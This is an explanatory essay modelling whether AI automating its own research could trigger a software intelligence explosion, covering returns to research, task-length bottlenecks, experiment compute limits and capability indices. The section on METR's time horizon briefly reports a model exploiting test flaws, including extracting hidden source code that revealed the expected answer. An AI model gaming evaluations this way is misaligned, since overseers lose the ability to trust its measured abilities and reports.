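The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. With C fixed, growth is faster than exponential when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec used the same substitution for AI that speeds up Moore's Law, long before the recent economic models.

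When AI takes over the research, it could make progress much faster than today's researchers do, even if r is below 1. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would soon reach many millions. The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating after this initial jump in speed.

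Progress can therefore be fast even in a fizzle. If the first doubling takes a month and λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r at 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. With r at 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the fifth would take less than five days.

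The value of r can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed set of computers. At that limit r would be 0. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit is just above the level at which AI can replace human researchers. People differ widely in ability, which suggests that the typical researcher is not close to the maximum. Developers will also probably train the first such systems with far more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, so there should be room for AI to learn more efficiently. These are reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't show how quickly r would fall as AI used up that room.

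### From idea sizes to returns

The model of random draws can connect r to the tail of idea sizes. The connection below is derived from that model and is not a published finding.

Suppose software efficiency equals the size of the best idea so far, each unit of research is one draw, and nobody duplicates anyone else's work, so λ is 1. With a Pareto tail, the best of n draws is roughly n^(1/k). If A = n^(1/k), then n = A^k, and differentiating gives

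dA/dt = (1/k) × R × A^(1−k)

This is Jones's equation with β equal to k. The returns to research are therefore 1/k, and the growth exponent once AI does the research is 2 − k.

| Tail index k | Returns to research r | Growth exponent p | Growth when AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | faster than exponential |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | exponential |
| 1.16 (the 80/20 rule) | 0.86 | 0.84 | slower than exponential |
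| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | a straight line |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1 | slower than a straight line |

The loop accelerates only if k is below 1. This requires an extremely heavy tail, in which the average size of an idea is infinite. Even the 80/20 rule corresponds to a lighter tail. The straight line at k = 2 is the same one as in the toy case in the first section.

The condition is less strict if several kinds of improvement multiply. Suppose software has three independent parts, such as the design of the network, the training data and the tools the model uses, and researchers divide their draws equally among them. Doubling the total effort multiplies the quality of each part by 2^(1/k), so it multiplies overall efficiency by 2^(3/k). The returns to research are then 3/k, and the loop accelerates whenever k is below 3. Real improvements overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so the benefit of having three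 parts would be smaller. Because improvements can multiply, an estimate of r above 1 doesn't show that k is below 1.

With an exponential tail, the value of the best of n ideas is roughly the natural logarithm of n, and r is about 1/ln(n), or 0.14 after a thousand draws and 0.07 after a million. Each further unit of efficiency takes 2.7 times as many draws as the last but adds only one unit to research speed, so the loop stalls, which is close to Yudkowsky's fizzle.

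Taking logarithms turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one, as it did for earthquakes, so the choice of scale for A matters. The feedback loop greatly limits that choice. Since R = C × A, doubling A must help research as much as doubling the number of computers, and a scale without this property is the wrong one for the equation. Erdil and colleagues point out that in practice it may still be unclear whether A should be a measured quantity X, its logarithm or e^X. They recommend the equation only where exponentially growing research should eventually produce exponential growth in A.

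Thin-tailed gains are more likely to outrun diminishing returns under combinatorial search. Suppose each unit of research finds a new ingredient, as in Jones's recipes, and AI can pick out the best combination with no extra effort. Under an exponential tail, the value of the best recipe rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, so doubling research doubles efficiency and r is exactly 1.

| Tail of idea sizes | r if each unit of research tests one idea | r if each unit of research adds an ingredient |
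|---|---|---|
| Normal | close to 0 and falling | 0.5 |
| Exponential | close to 0 and falling | 1 |
| Pareto | 1/k | rises without limit |

A Pareto tail would now lead to an explosion for any value of k, and an exponential tail would be at the threshold. But the assumptions are generous. If new ingredients get harder to find, the exponential case falls below 1. If AI has to test the recipes one at a time, the returns drop back to those in the middle column. An AI system good at recognising unpromising recipes might therefore speed up research much more than one that could only test them more efficiently.

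### Published estimates

Nobody has measured the tail of idea sizes in AI well enough to calculate r this way. Researchers have instead compared how fast software improved with how fast research input grew.

Ho and Whitfill did this for several areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), measuring research by the number of published papers. Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects these estimates and adds a new one. It also includes estimates from Eth and Davidson and from Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025).

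| Source | Data and method | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software; growth in efficiency divided by growth in research, then adjusted by judgement | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision; training efficiency compared with research input | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess; statistical model fitted to changes over time | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
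| Ho and Whitfill | Language models; Bayesian estimate from paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision; same method | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Mainly the cost of running language models; growth in efficiency divided by growth in laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Several of the estimates also rely on the same kind of computer vision data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each came from a different field.

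Chess has the lowest central estimate and some of the best data. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each of their areas, whereas chess ratings show how programs improved from one version to the next. However, chess programs are narrow, and their history includes a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers introduced neural networks, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to language models.

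The range of 1 to 4 depends partly on judgement. Eth and Davidson started from estimates by Epoch AI, including 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They also roughly estimated a value of 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

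They then considered two reasons r might be higher. Better training methods multiply with other gains, such as tools that help a finished model use its abilities, and this might raise r by a factor of up to 2. New abilities, which measurements of efficiency mostly miss, might raise it by another factor of 2. Together, these adjustments could raise r from 1 to 4. Both are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

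For comparison, Eth and Davidson put r at about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they say this may be too high. Values of r well above 1 are therefore not unusual for a technology, so software would not have to be exceptional to reach the threshold.

### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is that nobody knows how fast software efficiency is improving. *Efficiency vs Capability* combines four measurements, the lowest of which is far below the others. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have recently grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The last column below shows the r that each measurement implies if staff numbers are the right measure of research input.

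| What the measurement covers | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Changes to language models that help equally at every scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

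The top measurement is the most relevant, because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a given set of computers can support. It is also very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year, which corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 2.2. The measurements also cover different periods. For example, the staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the running costs cover only April 2024 to November 2025. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty, and learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

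Research input is also hard to measure. Counting papers on language models leaves out useful work in other fields, such as the residual connections that the Transformer relies on, which came largely from computer vision. Counting staff at leading laboratories leaves out universities, whose research has probably grown more slowly. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year while the wider research community grew only 1.5-fold, r would be about 2.3 instead of 1.07. New employees may also be less productive than earlier ones, in which case headcount exaggerates the growth of research input and makes r look too low.

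Erdil and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Any good measure of research should predict progress better than assuming that research makes no difference, which means setting λ to 0 in Jones's equation. They found that often none of the available measures clearly does so. Research must affect software, since people write the software, but in those cases the data are too poor to show how strongly, and the estimate of r depends heavily on the equation being right.

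Growing computing power may also account for much of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers, because developers had more and more computers for experiments throughout the period. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Eth and Davidson add that each increase in scale may have opened up easy improvements that nobody could look for before. With a fixed set of computers, no more of these would open up. They therefore lower their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

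Ho and Whitfill try to include computing power in research input. They estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by a factor of 2.3. Computing power seems to receive about two-thirds of the research budget, so they weight it at two-thirds and staff at one-third. With efficiency improving by a factor of 3 a year, r comes to about 0.96.

The feedback loop is weaker still if computing power doesn't grow. AI can then increase only the labour part of research input, which has a weight of one-third, so r has to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Equivalently, we can divide every estimate by three and keep the threshold at 1, which reduces the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Dividing by three assumes that labour's share of spending measures its importance to research, which is reasonable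 in a competitive market but may not be when labour suddenly becomes abundant.

Even accurate historical estimates might not apply to a software intelligence explosion. Jones designed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but in an explosion, research input could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of old data. For example, a laboratory could randomly assign different computing budgets to groups of researchers and see how many useful algorithms each group found.

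### Weak researchers and strong ones

Jones's equation treats research input as a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability* objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Setting λ below 1 doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough crowd can still reach any speed. If λ is 0.5, ten thousand students make progress only a hundred times as fast as one, but adding more students still increases the speed without limit. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. The experiments with teams of agents also support the objection, since extra copies often added very little to the best result.

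Ord replies that a model based on efficiency leaves out research that makes AI more intelligent. AI would presumably do that research whenever it brought faster progress than making itself cheaper to run, so he calls the efficiency model "something of a lower bound". These models also usually start at the point where AI can do research as well as people, so the additional researchers would be more like copies of Radford than like first-year students.

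This answers the complaint that the model ignores gains in intelligence, but it doesn't help if the model overestimates the value of copies. If a million Radfords soon got in each other's way, improvements in efficiency alone would not produce the growth that the equation predicts, and the prediction would not be a lower bound. Jones's equation puts no limit on how much copies can speed up progress, but Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many Radfords could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

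Copies of an AI system might also duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they share blind spots. If λ is 0.75 for human researchers and r has been 1.2, then β is 0.625. If λ were only 0.5 for AI researchers, r would fall to 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating, even though ideas were no harder to find than before. Historical estimates can't rule this out, because they are based on research done almost entirely by people.

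It is also unclear how gains in intelligence would affect r. One brilliant researcher may contribute as much as a great many average ones, so a small increase in intelligence could greatly increase research input. But Ho and Whitfill suggest that AI's intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than its efficiency, so using intelligence as the measure of output would lower r. Researchers have very little data on how much extra research each gain in intelligence produces, which they would need to combine the two effects.

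## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

The estimates of r in the previous section treat research as one kind of work and describe what happens once AI can do all of it. Before then, AI will do some research tasks while people do the rest. If the two sets of tasks depend on each other, the human tasks can limit how fast research progresses, however quickly AI does its share.

When some tasks speed up rapidly, the tasks that improve slowly take up a growing share of time and cost, until they limit the overall pace. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied the economics of the performing arts in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories have become much more productive, so live music has become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

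Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half spent writing code and half spent choosing what to test and interpreting the results. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 50 hours, so faster coding alone could at most double its speed. Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly says that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck at Anthropic, it limits what faster coding can achieve there.

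The limit is less strict if one kind of work can partly replace another. For example, a researcher who can run a thousand experiments can choose them less carefully. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is between 0 and 1, tasks are complements, and more of one can make up for a shortage of another only up to a ceiling. If σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes and there is no such ceiling.

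Karthik Tadepalli works out this ceiling in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI did its share of the tasks in unlimited quantities and people concentrated on the remainder, research could go faster by a factor of

(1 / share of work left to people)^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Share of work AI can do | Greatest speed-up, σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
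| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

Nobody has measured σ for AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation, and other models of AI and growth use 0.5 or 0.67. All of these values are based on how easily machines replace labour in the economy as a whole, which may be a poor guide to research. The choice of σ greatly affects the ceiling, as the table shows.

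### How METR measures task length

Ideally, we would measure how fast the human share is shrinking by listing all AI research tasks and recording which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has taken over each, but it has published only the overall shares. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon.

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

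In METR's January 2026 figures, the longest time horizon of any model doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223), which is a 3.6-fold increase per year. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (107 to 161), or 6.9-fold per year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a doubling time of about three months since 2024, so a forecast depends heavily on which years it extrapolates from.

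The measure also becomes unreliable for the best models, because the test has few tasks that are hard enough for them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). For many of the longest tasks, the human time is an estimate by someone who knows the task rather than a measurement. Of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more, people have completed only five under timed conditions.

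Timing people on longer tasks is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

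In November 2026, METR published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

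### From task lengths to automation

Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He counts tasks by the hours they occupy, so one 40-hour task matters as much as forty one-hour tasks. He also assumes that, above a certain length, these hours follow a Pareto distribution. The share of research that only people can do then falls as the horizon grows:

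human-only share = constant × (time horizon)^(−k)

Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k). With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.31 for k, that factor is 0.40, so AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining human work with each doubling. With his lowest estimate, 0.52, the factor is 0.70, and AI becomes able to do only about 30%.

If the horizon doubled every 131 days, the share of tasks that only humans can do would fall to a tenth of its starting value in about 11 months with k at 1.31, or about 2.3 years with k at 0.52. A heavier tail of task lengths (a lower k) therefore slows takeoff, although a heavier tail of idea sizes speeds it up.

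But automating more tasks isn't enough for an explosion. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers, its computers can supply as much AI labour as another 1,000 researchers, and σ is 0.5. The table shows how much research the laboratory can do under Tadepalli's formula, measured in human researchers.

| AI labour available | AI can do 50% of the work | AI can do 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
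| Equal to 1,000 researchers | 364 | about 1,100 |
| Equal to 1 million researchers | 400 | 9,920 |

Making the AI a thousand times as efficient raises output only from 364 to 400, because half of the work still depends on people. Extending the AI to 90% of the work instead raises output to about 1,100. Further automation would then add almost nothing, because the laboratory has only 1,100 workers, human and artificial combined. Making both improvements raises output to 9,920.

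Tadepalli therefore derives that a software intelligence explosion requires both *efficiency returns* and *capability returns* to exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the r of the previous section, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only work doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If either stays below 1, growth eventually slows, however large the other is.

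### Tadepalli's results

The estimate of capability returns starts with the time horizon, which doubles every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Part of this growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if computing power were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, or about 0.89 a year. Multiplying this by k, or 1.31, gives the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, 1.16 a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories, his measure of research input, grew at 0.86 a year. Dividing 1.16 by 0.86, and then by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives capability returns of about 3.45.

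Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research about 11-fold, when a 2-fold rise would be enough. However, the 95% interval for capability returns is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, his estimate of r in the previous section, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Capability returns alone were high enough in 37%, efficiency returns alone in 7%, and neither in the other 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

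The median draw in the simulation also has lower capability returns (2.01) than the central estimate, mainly because the central values of k and σ lie towards the favourable ends of their ranges. The next table shows how much these two inputs affect the returns. The 3.45 is Tadepalli's own result; the other returns are calculated from his formula, with the remaining inputs unchanged.

| Data used to estimate k | Number of tasks | k | Capability returns, σ = 0.61 | Capability returns, σ = 0 |
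|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks over 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| METR tasks over 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| METR tasks over 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 3.45 | 1.3 |
| Software developers' own tasks over 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

With k at 0.52, capability returns fall to about 1.4, still above the 1.07 for efficiency. The heavier tail would therefore delay automation but would not determine whether an explosion eventually happened. If σ were also 0, capability returns would be about 0.5, and human-only tasks would prevent an explosion even if AI became far cheaper to run.

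### Do task lengths have a Pareto tail?

The evidence for the tail is limited. METR's suite has 96 machine-learning, software and similar tasks with measured human times, and three-quarters of them take less than 1.3 hours. Tadepalli's central estimate relies on the 15 that take more than four hours. The suite also depends on which tasks METR chose to build and had the resources to time, and these may differ from the tasks AI researchers spend their hours on.

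Estimates of k rise from 0.52 to 1.31 as the assumed start of the tail moves from one hour to four. They should stay roughly the same if the tail is Pareto, so very long tasks may be rarer than a Pareto distribution implies.

It could also result from how METR collected the data. No task in the sample has a measured time above 18.5 hours, and some had an eight-hour limit. Leaving out the longest tasks makes any tail look thinner than it is.

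A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large this effect could be. Tadepalli's method takes the logarithm of each task's length divided by four hours, averages these logarithms, giving longer tasks more weight, and divides 1 by the average. If the tail were so heavy that k was close to 0, the hours of work between 4 and 18.5 hours would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average would then be half the logarithm of 18.5/4, or 0.77, and the method would give a k of 1.3. So the method could produce almost exactly the central estimate even if the tail were extremely heavy and METR had cut it off at 18.5 hours.

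Tadepalli compares his result with two other datasets. The first covers 246 tasks that experienced programmers chose from their own projects, but it provides little evidence about long tasks because METR had asked for tasks of at most two hours. The second, GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including one of 605 hours. It gives an index of 1.34, apparently close to the central estimate of 1.31.

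But the two figures aren't directly comparable, as Tadepalli notes, because the GDPval figure counts every task once instead of weighting it by its hours. If the number of tasks longer than T hours falls as T^(−1.34), the total hours in those tasks fall only as T^(−0.34). With k at 0.34, capability returns would be about 0.9 even with σ at 0.61. Few GDPval tasks resemble AI research, and the estimate depends heavily on the single longest task, so this is only weak evidence that the tail could be heavier than any Tadepalli simulated.

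A thinner tail would remove the bottleneck much sooner. If the tail were exponential, each doubling of the horizon would square the share of work that only people can do. The table starts with people doing half the work.

| Doublings of the time horizon | Exponential tail | Pareto, k = 1.31 | Pareto, k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 35% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 24% |
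| 3 | 0.4% | 3% | 17% |

With an exponential tail, capability returns would keep rising, and whether there was an explosion would depend only on efficiency. If no research task took longer than a year, for example, AI would take over all research tasks once its horizon passed a year. Tadepalli's model doesn't cover that possibility, because it always leaves some work for people.

Task length alone probably doesn't determine what AI can do, either. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But the success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. METR's tasks are tidier than most of this work, since they have a clear scope and automatic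 scoring and require little outside context.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data like OpenAI's, that horizons on real research tasks are much shorter than METR's chart suggests and are growing more slowly. Tadepalli's formula for capability returns uses only the growth rate, so shorter horizons alone would not change his central estimate of 3.45. If horizons on real research tasks grew half as fast as on METR's tasks, the estimate would drop to about 1.7.

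### The supply of experiments

Even if AI could do all the thinking and coding, its ideas would still have to be tested, which takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists four resources that might run short: human labour, and computing power for running experiments, running AI researchers and training new models. Tadepalli's model includes human labour and the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not experiments or training, although he calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

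Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. This is also an elasticity of substitution, but between labour and computing power instead of between tasks. Counting all the computing power used for research, they estimated it at 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. AI researchers could then keep speeding up progress without more computers.

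The result changed completely when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of experiments. If a laboratory's computing power and the size of the largest training runs both grow tenfold, the laboratory can still run only as many experiments at the largest scale as before. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of these experiments it could support, the elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity can't really be negative, so this means roughly 0, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

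A formula that falls between these extremes comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to study progress at one company:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Here the elasticity is 1. The table shows how much faster progress would be if research labour grew but computing power did not. The figures are calculated using Greenblatt's weights for every column, on the assumption that neither input is in surplus at the start.

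| Increase in research labour | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | no gain | 3.5 times | 5 times |
| 1,000 times | no gain | 45 times | 380 times |

Whitfill and Wu had little data, especially on wages and on how much computing power companies used for research, and plan randomised trials to get better estimates. Their two results differ so much because it is unclear how often AI researchers need experiments close to the scale of the largest models. The Transformer's growing advantage at scale suggests that small experiments can be misleading.

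Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at that standard. They also point out that some improvements, such as better tools for an already trained model, don't need large training runs.

More efficient training helps researchers a great deal if they can keep learning from models at a fixed level of capability. But a developer with more efficient methods would probably use them to train a stronger model with the same computers, and an experiment at a tenth of that model's scale would take as much computing power as before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that efficiency gains don't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed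 for experiments and final training runs in the same proportion.

After studying Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that it saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, including in computing power for experiments (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR was not confident about this, and its view had changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding also describes a company whose computing power could still grow, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without such growth.

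### When nobody can score the answer

Most tests of AI research, including nearly all of METR's original tasks, have answers that a program can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work without such answers. Agents tried to answer the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings.

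The two questions were how to control the personas language models adopt and how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. However, the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found a few minor results interesting, but thought neither agent had made substantial progress on its question.

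The agents started with ideas similar to those of the human researchers but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws the human experts later criticised, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

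The agents made poor decisions early and then carried them out competently. These failures don't look like the random slips in Ord's half-life model, where a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. But the original projects had taken people months, far longer than any measured time horizon, so the results are also consistent with Tadepalli's assumption that AI fails at tasks above a certain length. Testing agents on short tasks that require similar judgement would help show whether poor judgement or task length explains the failures.

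In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, but developers have since released stronger models. The AI reviews might also help developers train better research agents if the reviewers can recognise good research, but the experiment couldn't show whether they can because both papers were bad.

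Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. Much of it is improving a known score, which agents already do well. Suppose judgement takes up 5% of research hours and AI never learns to do it. By Tadepalli's formula, research could then go at most 20 times as fast with σ at 0, and about 2,000 times as fast with σ at 0.61. Either way, research speed would have a ceiling and there would be no self-sustaining explosion, but AI could still improve very quickly before research reached that ceiling.

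## Whether AI is already speeding up its own progress

AI could already be speeding up its own progress in a feedback loop, even though no AI company has fully automated its research. People who say this is happening may mean that AI is progressing fast, that its progress is accelerating, or that AI is causing the acceleration.

There is strong evidence that AI is progressing quickly. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. But fast progress can be steady rather than accelerating. Even if each year brings more progress than the last, the cause could be more chips, more staff or new ideas from people, rather than AI itself.

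*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also defines a stronger condition, a *self-sustaining* acceleration, which AI systems can keep up without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training compute. No company has held those inputs fixed, so nobody can observe such an acceleration directly. The closest evidence in existing data would be progress that keeps speeding up while staff and compute grow no faster than before.

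A single jump in the pace of progress would not be enough to show that each better model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year on some index, and AI tools then double its pace but help no further. Its yearly gains would be 15, 30, 30 and 30. If each better model also sped up work on the next, the gains might be 15, 30, 50 and 80. The two cases would look the same until the third year.

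### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over long periods. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch therefore fits one statistical model to many benchmarks, which gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

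A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The index has an arbitrary unit, and it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took tests in common with both.

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the top score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. It rose at a similar pace between GPT-5 and Astra, gaining 17 points in 13 months.

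The index therefore shows one clear acceleration, in 2024. AI is unlikely to have caused it by speeding up its own development, because even in early 2025 studies had not established that AI tools made engineers more productive. A more plausible explanation is that developers began training models to reason step by step at about the time of the acceleration.

Capability may still be accelerating in other units, despite the steady rate in ECI since then. As with Elo ratings in chess, each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would grow eightfold every year, so linear growth in ECI would mean exponential growth in task length.

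Progress can also be measured in revenue, which has grown faster than exponentially. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have raised the combined growth rate even if neither company's growth had sped up.

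That shift alone can make combined revenue growth accelerate. If one company's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and another's grows tenfold, and the second starts with 5% of the total, their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year, then 4.3-fold, 5.5-fold and 7.1-fold over the next three years, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it earns most of the revenue.

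A straight line in ECI also doesn't rule out that AI is helping. Each further point may take more research than the one before, and AI may be supplying the extra research.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop with *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. More efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research makes software more efficient. Multiplying the elasticities of these steps gives the strength of the whole loop, so a low elasticity at one step can offset high ones at the others. If the elasticities are 2, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.8. A 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of only 0.8%, and the gains keep shrinking with each round.

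For AI research, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

returns to research × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

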